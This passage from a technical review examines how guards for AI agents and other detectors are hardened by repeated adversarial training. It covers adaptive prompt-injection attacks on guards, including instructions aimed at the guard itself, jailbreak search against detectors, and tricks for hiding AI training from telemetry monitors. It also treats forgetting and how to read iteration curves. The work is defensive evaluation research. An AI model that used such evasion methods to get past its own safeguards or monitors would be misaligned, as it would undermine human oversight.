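Under the main rule, the evolving-archive guard missed about a quarter fewer violations than the fixed-archive guard (95% interval for the difference, 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points). But the fixed-archive guard flagged for verification 13 of the 15 violations that only the evolving-archive guard blocked. If every flag stops the call, the evolving-archive guard has no advantage, missing 16 of the 535 violations compared with 15 for the fixed-archive guard.

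Most of the improvement over ten rounds also came from turning requests for verification into blocks, since the untrained guard missed only 17 violations if every flag counts. Detection did improve somewhat, because under the stricter rule the guard stopped 67 harmless episodes, down from 78. In the first column alone, missed violations fall by more than half, which could suggest that the guard learned to recognise far more of them.

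The evolving archive also had little time to affect the comparison. It gained its first new strategy in round four and its last in round eight, so the two runs used identical strategies for the first few rounds. On a second test, using scenarios from groups that were not in the training data, the guards missed 14 and 12 of 152 violations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Performance did not improve in every round, and the round with the fewest missed violations was not always the one with the fewest false alarms. Training reduced the violations missed by a smaller guard, based on Qwen3-8B, from 33.1% to 21.1%, but raised the share of harmless episodes it stopped from 2.8% to 10.3%. Shang and colleagues generated training data with only one random seed, so they couldn't measure how much results would differ in a second run. A dip of a point or two between consecutive rounds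 is therefore not evidence of a collapse.

### Attacking the guard again after each round

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed test can miss most of the effect of adaptive training. They studied a guard for web agents that checks a page's HTML and a screenshot for injected instructions. They trained two versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, first on about 177,000 stored samples and then on 21,000 more. Half of those 21,000 contained instructions aimed at the guard itself, such as a false statement that the page had passed a security check.

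Three adaptive cycles followed, each on different websites. A language model wrote attacks, with five tries per sample, and kept notes on which attempts had worked. A second model call rejected attacks that were too weak to mislead an agent. The attacker moved on from a site after ten successes. Reinforcement learning then updated the guard on the successful attacks and an equal number of harmless pages.

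To test the guard, Cao and colleagues ran the same attacker on unfamiliar sites and gave it ten tries per sample.

| Guard | Samples with a successful attack, before the adaptive cycles | After three cycles | Recall on the stored test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 28.75% | 5.62% | 99.33% | 99.60% |
| 2 billion parameters | 21.88% | 3.12% | 99.47% | 99.67% |

After training on nearly 200,000 stored samples, the two guards caught over 99% of the attacks in the stored test, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded on more than a fifth of the samples. The adaptive cycles removed most of that weakness, while recall on the stored test had little room to rise. The attack success rates are consistent with a test of 160 samples. If that was the size, the final rates represent nine and five successful attacks, too few to compare the two guards.

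The test attacker used the same language model and procedure as the training attacker, so the guard may have learned patterns specific to that attacker. Cao and colleagues also tried a different attacker, which rewrote injections for tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. It succeeded about 3% of the time against both guards. But they don't report how the guards did on this test before the adaptive cycles, so the low rate may not be due to the cycles. A guard that flagged every unfamiliar text would also let few attacks through. The reported false positive rates, all below 0.4%, don't rule this out, because they were measured on web pages in live browsing tasks and not on the documents in this test.

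### New attacks that are too much alike

Rewriting the attacks in every round isn't enough if they all exploit the same weakness. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested this in *REPLICANT* (2026) on seven Android malware detectors, four of which are neural networks. They inserted code fragments from harmless apps into malicious ones, which left the malware's behaviour intact but changed the features that the detectors use. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked the current detector, added the successful variants to its training set and retrained it.

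Two attackers chose from the same fragments. The greedy one, called APG, always added the fragment that most reduced the detector's suspicion score. The other learned a strategy by reinforcement learning, starting from scratch in each round and trying many combinations along the way. Every successful variant it found while learning went into the detector's training set. After 15 rounds, both attackers tried again with full access to the detector's scores. The table gives their success rates.

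| Detector | Trained on learned attacks: learned attacker | Trained on learned attacks: greedy attacker | Trained on greedy attacks: learned attacker | Trained on greedy attacks: greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepDrebin (neural) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA (neural) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC (neural) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
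| DRMD (neural) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |

After DRMD trained on greedy attacks, further greedy attacks succeeded only 12.2% of the time, but the learned attacker succeeded 86.4% of the time. RAMDA had the same problem. These detectors trained on new attacks in every round, so the attacks were never out of date, but those attacks covered only a small part of what an attacker could do.

Not every detector followed this pattern. DeepDrebin gained nearly as much from greedy attacks as from learned ones, and HCC remained vulnerable to the greedy attacker after either kind of training. McFadden and colleagues attribute the average difference to the variety of the examples, since the greedy attacker attacks a given app the same way every time. But the learned attacker may also have supplied more examples, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of number from that of variety. Still,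 this is the best-replicated of the five studies, with ten random seeds and two training periods for each result.

Even the narrow training did not cause a collapse. The learned attacker's success rate fell over the 15 rounds of training on greedy attacks, though more slowly than the greedy attacker's. An unhardened detector let through nearly every modified app, so letting through 62.4% was still an improvement.

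Language models trained against one evolving attacker can also be weak against another. Qi and colleagues attacked four released models that two other groups had trained this way. With up to 60 tries per request, their attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, depending on the model.

### When the attacker levels off

A plateau can reflect the attacker's effort as much as the detector's strength. McFadden and colleagues found that with a fixed training budget, their attacker produced hardly any new successful variants after five rounds. When they doubled the attacker's training updates every five rounds, it kept finding new variants through round 15. A developer who had stopped at round five because so few new variants were appearing would have left weaknesses in the detector that a longer search could find.

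Robustness can also depend on which tools the attacker had during training. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available code fragments. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the researchers gave the attackers the remaining fragments in five steps, without changing the detectors, the learned attacker's success rose to 91.3%. For detectors hardened on greedy attacks, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

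If attackers acquired those fragments over several months, an operator who measured attack success each month would see a curve much like a collapse. The detector would not have changed, so neither overfitting nor forgetting could explain the curve. The obvious remedy would be to retrain the detector with the new fragments. Restoring an earlier version would not help.

Retraining can weaken a hardened detector if it leaves out the attacks. McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors over time with newly labelled apps, as developers do to keep up with changes in ordinary software and malware. The average success rate of an attacker fixed at the start rose from 0.1% without updates to 19.4% with them. When each update included one round of new attacks, the rate stayed at 0.6%, so the detectors' forgetting was caused by the missing attacks and not by the number of updates.

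### Which curves are missing

The studies differ in both their training data and their test data. Grouping the curves by both shows which combinations have little evidence.

| Training attacks | Tested on stored attacks | Tested on fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One stored set | CoDeL: plateau after three rounds | No curve |
| New attacks, fixed methods | DARWIN with 50 strategies: close to a plateau; AgentPolicyForge: uneven gain | REPLICANT with greedy attacks: gain, slower against the other attacker |
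| New attacks, evolving or relearned methods | DARWIN: gain; AgentPolicyForge: uneven gain | CoDeL, WARD and REPLICANT: gain |

Two of the curves level off or nearly do, the others improve, and none collapses. For some curves, only the first and last values are published, so a temporary rise or fall could be missing. These results are still weak evidence of how common collapses are, because the only empty cell is the one where the two-feature worked example peaked and then collapsed.

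CoDeL's plateau on stored attacks leaves that gap open, because the agent could equally have been improving, standing still or getting worse against new attacks. Yang and colleagues already had a search procedure for finding new attacks. Running it against the agent saved after each round on the frozen suite would provide the missing result, at least for agents.

Training on stored attacks improved Qi and colleagues' guard but made Rivas and Frank's income classifier more vulnerable. The two results don't conflict, because Rivas and Frank ran new attacks on the finished classifier, while Qi and colleagues tested their guard on public prompts that no one had adapted to it. The guard may also have done better because it started from a model that already recognised most harmful prompts.

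Training in several of these studies was also too limited to reveal much overfitting. DARWIN's 20 rounds amount to about 320 updates of the weights, and AgentPolicyForge's ten rounds to 100. AgentPolicyForge mixed examples from earlier rounds into each new one, REPLICANT kept earlier attacks in its training set, and CoDeL penalised responses that strayed far from those the agent gave at the start of the round. These precautions are sensible, but the lack of a collapse in these studies doesn't show that a detector would avoid one after hundreds of passes over the same few thousand attacks.

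Publication bias probably skews the evidence further. Each of these papers introduces a new training method, so the researchers had good reason to choose settings under which the detector kept improving. If a run had collapsed during development, they would most likely have lowered the learning rate or changed the mix of data, and left the collapsed run out of the paper.

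## Can training on attacks damage performance on ordinary inputs and older attacks?

Training on attacks can damage performance on both ordinary inputs and older attacks, especially when the training data contain only attacks. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when training a neural network on new data makes it worse at what it learned before. McCloskey and Cohen first reported the effect in 1989, according to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026).

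Forgetting can cause accuracy to collapse even if the attacks are fresh and strong and the network memorises nothing. This can happen whenever the training set covers a narrower range of inputs than the detector will receive. Each update moves the decision boundary to fit the training examples. No examples constrain the boundary elsewhere, so the detector can start to misclassify harmless inputs or earlier attacks.

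### How attack-only training moves the boundary

A detector that flags every input has 100% accuracy on a test of 1,000 attacks. If the test also includes 1,000 harmless inputs, its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. A developer who trains and tests only on attacks could therefore see a perfect score from a detector that can't tell attacks from harmless inputs.

Attack-only training pushes a detector in this direction, as another example with invented numbers shows. A harmful input scores $1+b$ and a harmless one scores $-1+b$, where $b$ is a constant that training can adjust. A positive score means "harmful". With the logistic loss, each harmful example pushes $b$ up and each harmless example pushes it down, with strengths

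$$\text{up} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1+b}}, \qquad \text{down} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1-b}}.$$

At $b=0$, the upward push from the attack and the downward push from the harmless input are both 0.27, so a balanced training set leaves $b$ unchanged. If the set contains only attacks, nothing pushes $b$ down. The upward push shrinks as $b$ rises but never reaches zero, so $b$ keeps rising, and once it passes 1 the detector flags the harmless input too.

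A few harmless examples can prevent this. At $b=1$, a harmless example pushes $b$ down with strength 0.5, while an attack pushes it up with only 0.12 because the detector already classifies the attack confidently. One harmless example for every four attacks therefore keeps $b$ just below 1, but one for every five is too few. Mixing earlier data into new training is called replay. This calculation shows why a small share of replay can work, but it can't be used to choose the share for a real network, which can drift in many more directions.

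### Forgetting ordinary inputs

The clearest evidence from a detector comes from *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Their guard labels prompts as safe or unsafe and is built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. The researchers updated it on ten kinds of jailbreak, one kind at a time, using only attack prompts, about 50 for each kind.

They compared two ways of updating the guard, starting from the original version for each jailbreak. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small set of added weights. The table shows averages over the ten jailbreaks.

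| Update method | Jailbreaks caught | F1 on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 99% | 0.852 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.800 |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. The ordinary test set contained 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones, all in plain language. If unsafe prompts count as the positive class, as is usual, a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of

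$$\frac{2 \times 640}{2 \times 640 + 314} = 0.803.$$

The fully fine-tuned guard did no better than that. It was updated separately for each of the ten jailbreaks, yet its F1 always stayed between 0.800 and 0.801, which would be surprising if it could still tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. It probably flagged nearly everything. The false positive rate would show whether it did, but Yang, Fu and colleagues report only F1 for this comparison.

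With LoRA, F1 changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates, which the paper takes as a sign of minimal forgetting. F1 is too coarse to establish this, because a guard's errors can change substantially while its F1 stays the same. For example, a guard that catches 80% of unsafe prompts and flags 16% of safe ones can have an F1 of 0.852, and so can one that catches every unsafe prompt and flags 71% of safe ones.

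Attack-only training does not always do this kind of damage. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, retrained a language classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model wrote new examples, and the researchers kept those that the classifier got wrong but three other models labelled as intended. They then varied how many of these adversarial examples they used for each original one. These are the results for their best method of generating examples:

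| Test set | Before retraining | Adversarial examples only | One adversarial per original | Four adversarial per original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (original task) | 88.48% | 90.54% | 90.78% | 92.60% |
| Adversarial NLI | 75.04% | 79.12% | 80.43% | 80.95% |
| MultiNLI | 54.67% | 69.21% | 69.37% | 71.99% |

Kazoom and colleagues warn that training only on adversarial examples can lead to catastrophic forgetting, and they recommend the four-to-one mixture. Yet accuracy on the original task rose by two points even without the original data, though it rose more when that data was included. Part of the four-to-one mixture's advantage may also come from having more data, because their formula keeps the original set fixed and adds more adversarial examples as the ratio rises.

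The labels probably explain much of the difference from AdaptiveGuard. The language classifier's adversarial examples covered all three labels, so it couldn't lower its loss by always giving the same answer. AdaptiveGuard's update prompts were all labeled "unsafe", so flagging everything would fit them perfectly.

Labels also matter in interpreting a more optimistic result from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025). Their paper, *AMUN*, presents a method for removing the influence of particular training images from a classifier. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, made adversarial versions of 10% of its training images with the smallest changes they could, and fine-tuned the network for 20 epochs. Test accuracy after fine-tuning on the full training set plus the adversarial images was about the same as after fine-tuning on ordinary images. Fine-tuning on the adversarial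 images alone lowered accuracy somewhat, but the network retained noticeable accuracy. They concluded that fine-tuning on adversarial examples does not lead to catastrophic forgetting.

However, each adversarial image carried the wrong label that the network already gave it, whereas adversarial training uses the correct label. Suppose a detector gives a disguised attack a 20% probability of being harmful. The logistic loss pushes the score up with strength 0.8 if the label is "harmful", but down with strength 0.2 if the label is the detector's own answer, "harmless". The second update disturbs the detector less because it is smaller and reinforces what the detector already does. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that accuracy depended on pairing the adversarial images with the network's own wrong answers. A detector's developer can't use such wrong labels, because they would train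 the detector to let attacks through.

### Forgetting older attacks

A detector can also keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs while losing its resistance to earlier attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studied this in image classifiers. The researchers trained each network against one kind of attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it on a new kind for ten. In one case, the first attack changed pixel values and the second distorted the image spatially. Fine-tuning on only the new attack reduced robustness to the old one. The researchers computed every attack against the current network, so outdated adversarial examples can't explain the loss.

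They also derived a limit on how far robustness to two attacks can differ. Let $h(x)$ be the network's raw output for input $x$, and let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the altered inputs that each attack can produce. With high probability, the losses $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ under the two attacks satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2 \le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert\Big)+D,$$

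where $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the output, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. If neither attack can move the output far, both losses stay close to the loss without an attack, so they also stay close to each other.

Dai and colleagues therefore added a penalty on how far an attack moves the output. Across a sequence that included three different attacks, this raised accuracy against the worst attack on each image by 5.48 points. However, the formula limits only the gap between the two losses, and a network that gave the same output for every image would have no gap but would be useless.

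Real detectors can forget in the same way, as McFadden and colleagues' Android malware detectors did when updates left out attacks.

A study of social media bots is probably not another example, though it resembles one. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained EvoBot, a language model that writes posts in the style of human users, against a detector of bot accounts. In each of four rounds, they trained a new classifier on posts from the latest bot, and the detector's output was a weighted sum of all the classifiers so far. Later detectors did better on average across all versions of the bot, but the second-round detector could do worse than the first-round one against the first-round bot.

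Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for that dip. According to Kong and colleagues, the classifier added in the second round had just trained on posts from the first-round bot, which were new to the first-round detector. The detector was therefore weaker on its newest training material, whereas forgetting would have weakened it on its oldest. The weighted sum should also limit forgetting, because the earlier classifiers still contribute to every decision. The researchers suggest that the detector overfitted to early posts that were weak or too similar to one another.

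The best results on older attacks come from a system that trains no weights. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a guardrail in which a language model judges prompts by a list of written rules. In each round, an attacker searched for jailbreaks that got through, and another model added new rules to the list. After four rounds, the attacker failed on 45% of the harmful requests, up from 0% at first. When it succeeded, it needed 11.09 attempts on average, up from 1.50 at the start. Later guardrails also did better against the attacks from earlier rounds.

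Huang and colleagues conclude that their method avoids catastrophic forgetting, and it does, because a new rule doesn't overwrite an old one. For the same reason, the result is little evidence about neural networks in training. The greater risk with a growing list of rules is that it blocks too much. The researchers checked each new version on three harmless prompts for every harmful one and reported a very low false positive rate. They measured that rate on the same sets of prompts they used for the checks, so users may see a higher one.

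AdaptiveGuard's results on older attacks are harder to interpret. Yang, Fu and colleagues also updated a single guard on all ten jailbreaks in sequence, without resetting it between updates. It caught 100% of the test prompts for every jailbreak, or 98% on average when they stopped each update early, but a guard that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. They tested each jailbreak only after its own update, so the results don't show whether the guard still caught the first jailbreak after learning the tenth.

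### Why some updates cause forgetting and others don't

Replay alone doesn't explain the different results. The next table lists updates that used no earlier training data, along with RvB, which kept its earlier rules.

| Study | What the update changed | Labels on the new data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Fu and colleagues, full fine-tuning | All weights | All "unsafe" | F1 no better than flagging everything |
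| Yang, Fu and colleagues, LoRA | A small set of added weights | All "unsafe" | F1 steady |
| Dai and colleagues, new attack only | Network weights | Correct, all classes | Less robust to the first attack |
| Kazoom and colleagues, adversarial examples only | Network weights | Correct, all classes | More accurate on the original task |
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, adversarial images only | Network weights | The network's own wrong answers | Some loss of accuracy |
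| Huang and colleagues | Added rules | Not applicable | Better against older attacks |

AdaptiveGuard compares update methods most directly, since its two versions were trained on the same prompts. LoRA limits how the network can change, which is probably why it did less damage. Including every class in the training data removes the incentive to give every input the same answer, but Dai and colleagues' result shows that it doesn't preserve resistance to older attacks. The new training also needs either some of those attacks or a penalty that preserves resistance to them.

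These precautions resemble the three types of remedy listed in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. Regularisation penalises changes to weights or outputs that mattered for earlier tasks, replay mixes in stored examples, and architectural methods add new parameters for new tasks. Architectural methods are difficult to use when a detector has to respond quickly. For instance, Kong and colleagues' final detector combines five classifiers.

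### Does repeating the same data make forgetting worse?

A detector trained repeatedly on one attack set might also forget more easily during its next update, though the evidence comes from a language model that solves mathematics problems, not from a detector. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained three copies of a nine-billion-parameter model for the same number of updates. The "drilled" copy saw 579 worked solutions about eight times each. The "once-trained" copy saw 4,480 different solutions once each. The "fresh-solution" copy saw the drilled copy's problems just as often, but with a new correct solution each time.

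Sheikh then trained all three on material that didn't teach mathematics. The milder version was one pass through a set of everyday instructions. The two harsher versions used three times the learning rate for 20 updates, one on instructions and the other on puzzles with bare answers.

| Copy | Before further training | Instructions, one pass | Instructions, high rate | Bare answers, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
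| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The damage does not show in the first column. The fresh-solution copy was trained on as few problems as the drilled one, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. Under the high-rate instructions, the drilled copy lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained copy, depending on the run.

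A larger model, with 35 billion parameters, showed a more dramatic drop, but this result is less reliable evidence. The drilled version's score on 59 hard competition problems fell from 72.0% to 11.4% during instruction training at the high rate. The version that had seen each solution once fell only from 78.8% to 77.5%. But the original model, which Sheikh had not trained on mathematics, fell from 79.7% to 5.9%, so repetition isn't needed for a collapse under these conditions. Sheikh tested fresh solutions only on the smaller model.

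Replay also helped here. In a gentler test with 60 updates on instructions, the drilled copy lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained copy, but only 1.1 points more when old solutions made up 6.25% of each batch. Sheikh did not try replay at the high learning rate. After the high-rate instruction training, five updates on 160 new solutions closed 98% of the gap, so that training had evidently suppressed the model's reasoning without erasing it.

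This suggests that training a detector repeatedly on one attack set could leave a weakness that appears only after a later, unrelated update, such as retraining on new harmless files. Rewriting the attacks on each pass might prevent this, even if the underlying harmful requests stay the same. This is a conjecture, and it may not hold for every detector. The drilled model often failed by breaking off its reasoning early, which can't happen to a classifier that outputs a single score. When Sheikh taught the model a procedure it could not already perform within the allowed length, repetition mainly reduced how much it learned, and the drilled copy lost no more points afterwards than the once-trained copy. The warning therefore best fits guards built on models that already recognise most harmful prompts.

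## How can a collapse be recognised in iteration curves?

One accuracy curve is rarely enough to explain a fall, because very different causes can produce the same shape. Four curves on the same time axis usually narrow it down:

- The stored set, meaning the attacked examples that the detector trains on. If training regenerates its attacks, this curve uses the current training attack on a fixed sample of training inputs.
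- Fresh attacks of the training kind, computed against the current detector on new inputs.
- A stronger attack or a held-out attack family, also on new inputs.
- New benign inputs.

The first three curves show the share of attacks that the detector catches, and the last shows the share of benign inputs that it lets through. The attacker needs the same budget at every checkpoint, or the curves will also reflect changes in the attacker's effort.

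The next table lists how each cause should affect the four curves. These patterns follow from the mechanisms in the earlier sections. Much of the evidence for those mechanisms comes from image classifiers, so a real detector may not match the patterns exactly. Two causes can also act at once.

| Cause | Stored set | Fresh attacks, training kind | Stronger or held-out attacks | Benign inputs | Deciding check |
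|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale attacks | Stays high | May rise, then falls | Usually falls too | Little change | Fresh attacks succeed even on training inputs |
| Gradual overfitting | Keeps rising | Falls slowly | Falls slowly | Steady or slightly better | Strong fresh attacks still fail on most training inputs |
| Sudden overfitting | Jumps up | Jumps up | Falls to nearly zero | Steady or better | On training inputs, the strong attack succeeds and the weak one fails |
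| Forgetting | High on the newest attacks | High on the newest kind | Falls on older families | Often falls | The fall begins when the training data change |
| Changed test | Moves only if its own test changed | Same | Same | Same | An old checkpoint does just as badly on the new test |
| Chance | Small, unrelated movements | Same | Same | Same | The drop disappears on new test inputs |

Stale attacks and gradual overfitting are easy to confuse because in both cases the stored curve stays high while the two curves for new attacks fall. Attacking the training inputs again distinguishes the two causes. A detector that has only learned the marks of old attacks is vulnerable to new attacks on any input, but one that has memorised its training inputs still resists attacks on those inputs.

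Sudden overfitting looks like a success if the third curve is missing or its attack takes too few steps.

### HASTE: a steep fall without any training

*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a curve that is easy to misread. HASTE, a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, searches for malicious prompts that a detector misses. The language model GPT-4o writes new prompts based on earlier ones, and a released prompt-injection detector classifies them. In the most aggressive setting, the next iteration starts only from the prompts that the detector missed, and another model paraphrases the results.

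The detector's accuracy fell from 95.91% to 37.00% in one iteration and reached 31.76% after ten. The researchers never retrained the detector in this experiment, so its weights were the same at every point, even though the drop would look much like sudden overfitting on a graph. Only the prompts changed, and the procedure selected ones that were hard for this particular detector. When GPT-4o wrote new prompts without this selection or the paraphrasing, accuracy was still 95.68% after one iteration and 93.49% after ten.

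The 37% is accuracy across all test prompts, half of which were benign, rather than a detection rate for attacks. A detector that missed every attack and passed every benign prompt would score 50%, so the detector that scored 37% must have flagged at least 26% of the benign prompts. The paper describes the drop as a reduction of about 64% in the detection of malicious prompts, but part of it must come from false alarms. HASTE paraphrases benign prompts as well as malicious ones, which may have caused the false alarms. In a separate test that combined paraphrasing with changes to spelling and format, the same detector classified only 27.6% of benign prompts correctly, but at least 92% of each type of attack.

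Chen, Aranda and colleagues did retrain the detector in another experiment, and its accuracy rose. They tested it on 1,000 prompts set aside before the first iteration. The original detector scored 82.12%. Versions retrained on prompts from the most aggressive setting scored 93.23% after five iterations and 94.24% after ten.

Most of this kind of improvement came from fewer false alarms. By iteration five in a similar setting, without paraphrasing, accuracy on benign prompts had risen from 70.4% to 89.7%, while detection of the four attack types had risen by between 0.4 and 4.1 points. On altered prompts, the same retrained detector's accuracy on benign inputs rose from 27.6% to 89.7%, but its detection of role-play attacks fell from 98.4% to 92.2%, a drop that a single accuracy curve would have hidden behind the large overall improvement.

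One retrained detector also had a dip that could be mistaken for the start of a collapse. After training on prompts from the plain setting, it scored 81.06% at iteration five and 92.80% at iteration ten. The initial drop of about one point is too small to distinguish from chance, but it combined a 6.9-point fall in accuracy on benign prompts with a 5.1-point rise in detection of obfuscated attacks. The detector had probably become more prone to flag prompts in general.

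These results don't include a curve for fresh attacks on the retrained detectors, so it isn't clear how many newly selected prompts the detectors would miss.

### How large does a drop have to be?

If a detector classifies a share $p$ of $n$ independent test items correctly, the 95% interval around that share is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 items, the interval extends 3.1 points either way at 50% accuracy and 1.9 points at 90%. If only 500 of the items are attacks, the interval around a 50% detection rate extends 4.4 points either way. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 9,600 attacks.

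The formula assumes the items are independent. Suppose 1,000 attacks consist of 100 templates with ten variants each, and the detector always catches either all the variants of a template or none. The test then contains only 100 independent results, and the interval at 50% accuracy widens to 9.8 points either way. A changed result on one template can move the curve by one point.

Chen, Aranda and colleagues judge small movements in their curves by checking whether the 95% intervals overlap. In one setting, accuracy was 65.26% at iteration two and 65.87% at iteration five, and they attribute the difference to chance because the intervals overlap. The conclusion is sound here, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. For two independent measurements near 50%, each on 1,000 items, the intervals overlap until the measurements are 6.2 points apart, but a difference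 of 4.4 points is already significant at the usual 5% level.

Testing both checkpoints on the same items gives a more precise comparison, because the items on which they agree cancel out. Suppose the later checkpoint, tested on 1,000 items, misses 40 that the earlier one got right and gets right 20 that the earlier one missed. Accuracy has dropped by only two percentage points. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{40+20}$, or 7.7. The observed difference of 20 is 2.6 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

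That calculation covers only the choice of test items. Training runs also differ, so a developer who wants to know whether a training method causes a collapse needs to repeat the run with several random seeds.

### Part of a peak can be selection

Developers usually look for the highest point on a curve, and the highest point tends to be a lucky one. Take 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and test each on its own 1,000 items. The standard error of each measurement is 1.58 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint reads about

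$$1.87 \times 1.58 \approx 3.0$$

points too high. If the developer tests that checkpoint again on new items, its accuracy will appear to drop by three points, although nothing about the detector has changed.

The effect is smaller when all the checkpoints are tested on the same items, because they tend to misclassify the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess halves to about 1.5 points. Selection can therefore explain a modest peak but not a fall of 30 points. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of inputs and reporting its accuracy on another avoids the problem.

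The choice of random seed can have the same effect. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reran MTK, a jailbreak detector that examines a language model's internal activations, with 50 random seeds on each of four language models. The seed in the released code ranked first by average performance for three of the models and second for the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the developers chose those seeds, but someone who used only them would get an unusually favourable picture of MTK's performance.

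A test set can also lose its value gradually as developers keep making decisions based on it. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) describes a check for this that needs no new data. The check alters test images adversarially, for example by shifting them a few pixels, and estimates the ordinary error rate from the altered images, weighting each one to correct for the alteration. This estimate should agree with the error rate on the original images if the model is independent of the test set, but should differ if the model has overfitted to those exact images, because its error on them will be misleadingly low.

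When applied to two well-known ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, the check detected their dependence on their training images with near certainty. It found no sign of overfitting to the test images, although many researchers had reused them for years. This is reassuring about large image benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about a detector whose developer has compared dozens of checkpoints on the same thousand attacks. The check is also hard to transfer to other kinds of input, because it requires alterations that leave an input about as likely to occur as before. A small shift of a photograph plausibly meets that condition, but a rewritten prompt or a padded program may not.

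Developers who expect to make several revisions can divide the test data in advance. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Guardrail* for a guardrail at Uber that uses a language model to compare each message with a written list of permitted requests. They split a benchmark into three parts and revised the list after studying the errors on each part, so every version was tested on messages that had not influenced it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. With roughly 670 messages in each part, the first gain is convincing, but the second is well within the margin of error.

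### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

A random tenth of the attacks is not a held-out family, because the other nine tenths contain close relatives of every test item. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the difference between these two kinds of test set for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations. The paper used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input.

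With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, AUROC was 0.997 on new samples from the datasets used in training. AUROC was 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. For the six datasets with official test sets, the loss of accuracy ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Many datasets in the collection contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time.

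Leave-one-family-out testing applies the same procedure to kinds of attack. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used it in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* to test a detector that decides whether a graphics chip is training an AI model. The detector is a random forest, not a neural network, and uses nine readings such as power draw and memory use. Over five rounds, the researchers invented 20 families of tricks for disguising training as other work, and retrained the detector after each round.

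The detector caught 100% of the disguised training in every family it had trained on. For each family, the researchers then trained a version without it and measured how often that version caught the missing family. Detection averaged 92.2% across all 20 families, but it fell to 59.1% for training that kept the chip lightly loaded and 42.6% for one of the attacks designed with knowledge of the detector's internals. The lightly loaded case was one of the simplest tricks, from round one, so an attack's sophistication didn't predict how often the detector would catch it. An average curve would have hidden both failures, which is a good reason to plot each held-out family separately.

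Even these figures may be optimistic. A close relative of the hardest family, from the same round, stayed in the training data. The researchers had also added new features to the detector after an attack beat an earlier version by reserving memory in advance, so the choice of features still reflects what they learned from that attack, even when its data is removed from training.

Near-duplicates need the same care as families. Rahman and Tajdari cut 1,396 runs into 26,496 overlapping 30-second windows and kept all windows from one run in either the training data or the test data. Pal and colleagues do the same with related conversations, near-duplicate messages and variants from one attack campaign. Developers should form these groups before they paraphrase or otherwise multiply the data, because related examples are much harder to find afterwards.

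Training one detector per family takes a lot of computation if each training run is long. A developer who wants a curve over time can instead hold two or three dissimilar families out of a single run and test every checkpoint on them. One family isn't enough, because the best checkpoint on one kind of attack may be a poor choice for another. Liu found a similar mismatch when ranking released prompt-injection detectors by the share of attacks they caught. The rankings on two benchmarks, BIPIA and AgentDojo, were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01).

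### Why a good ranking score can hide a failure

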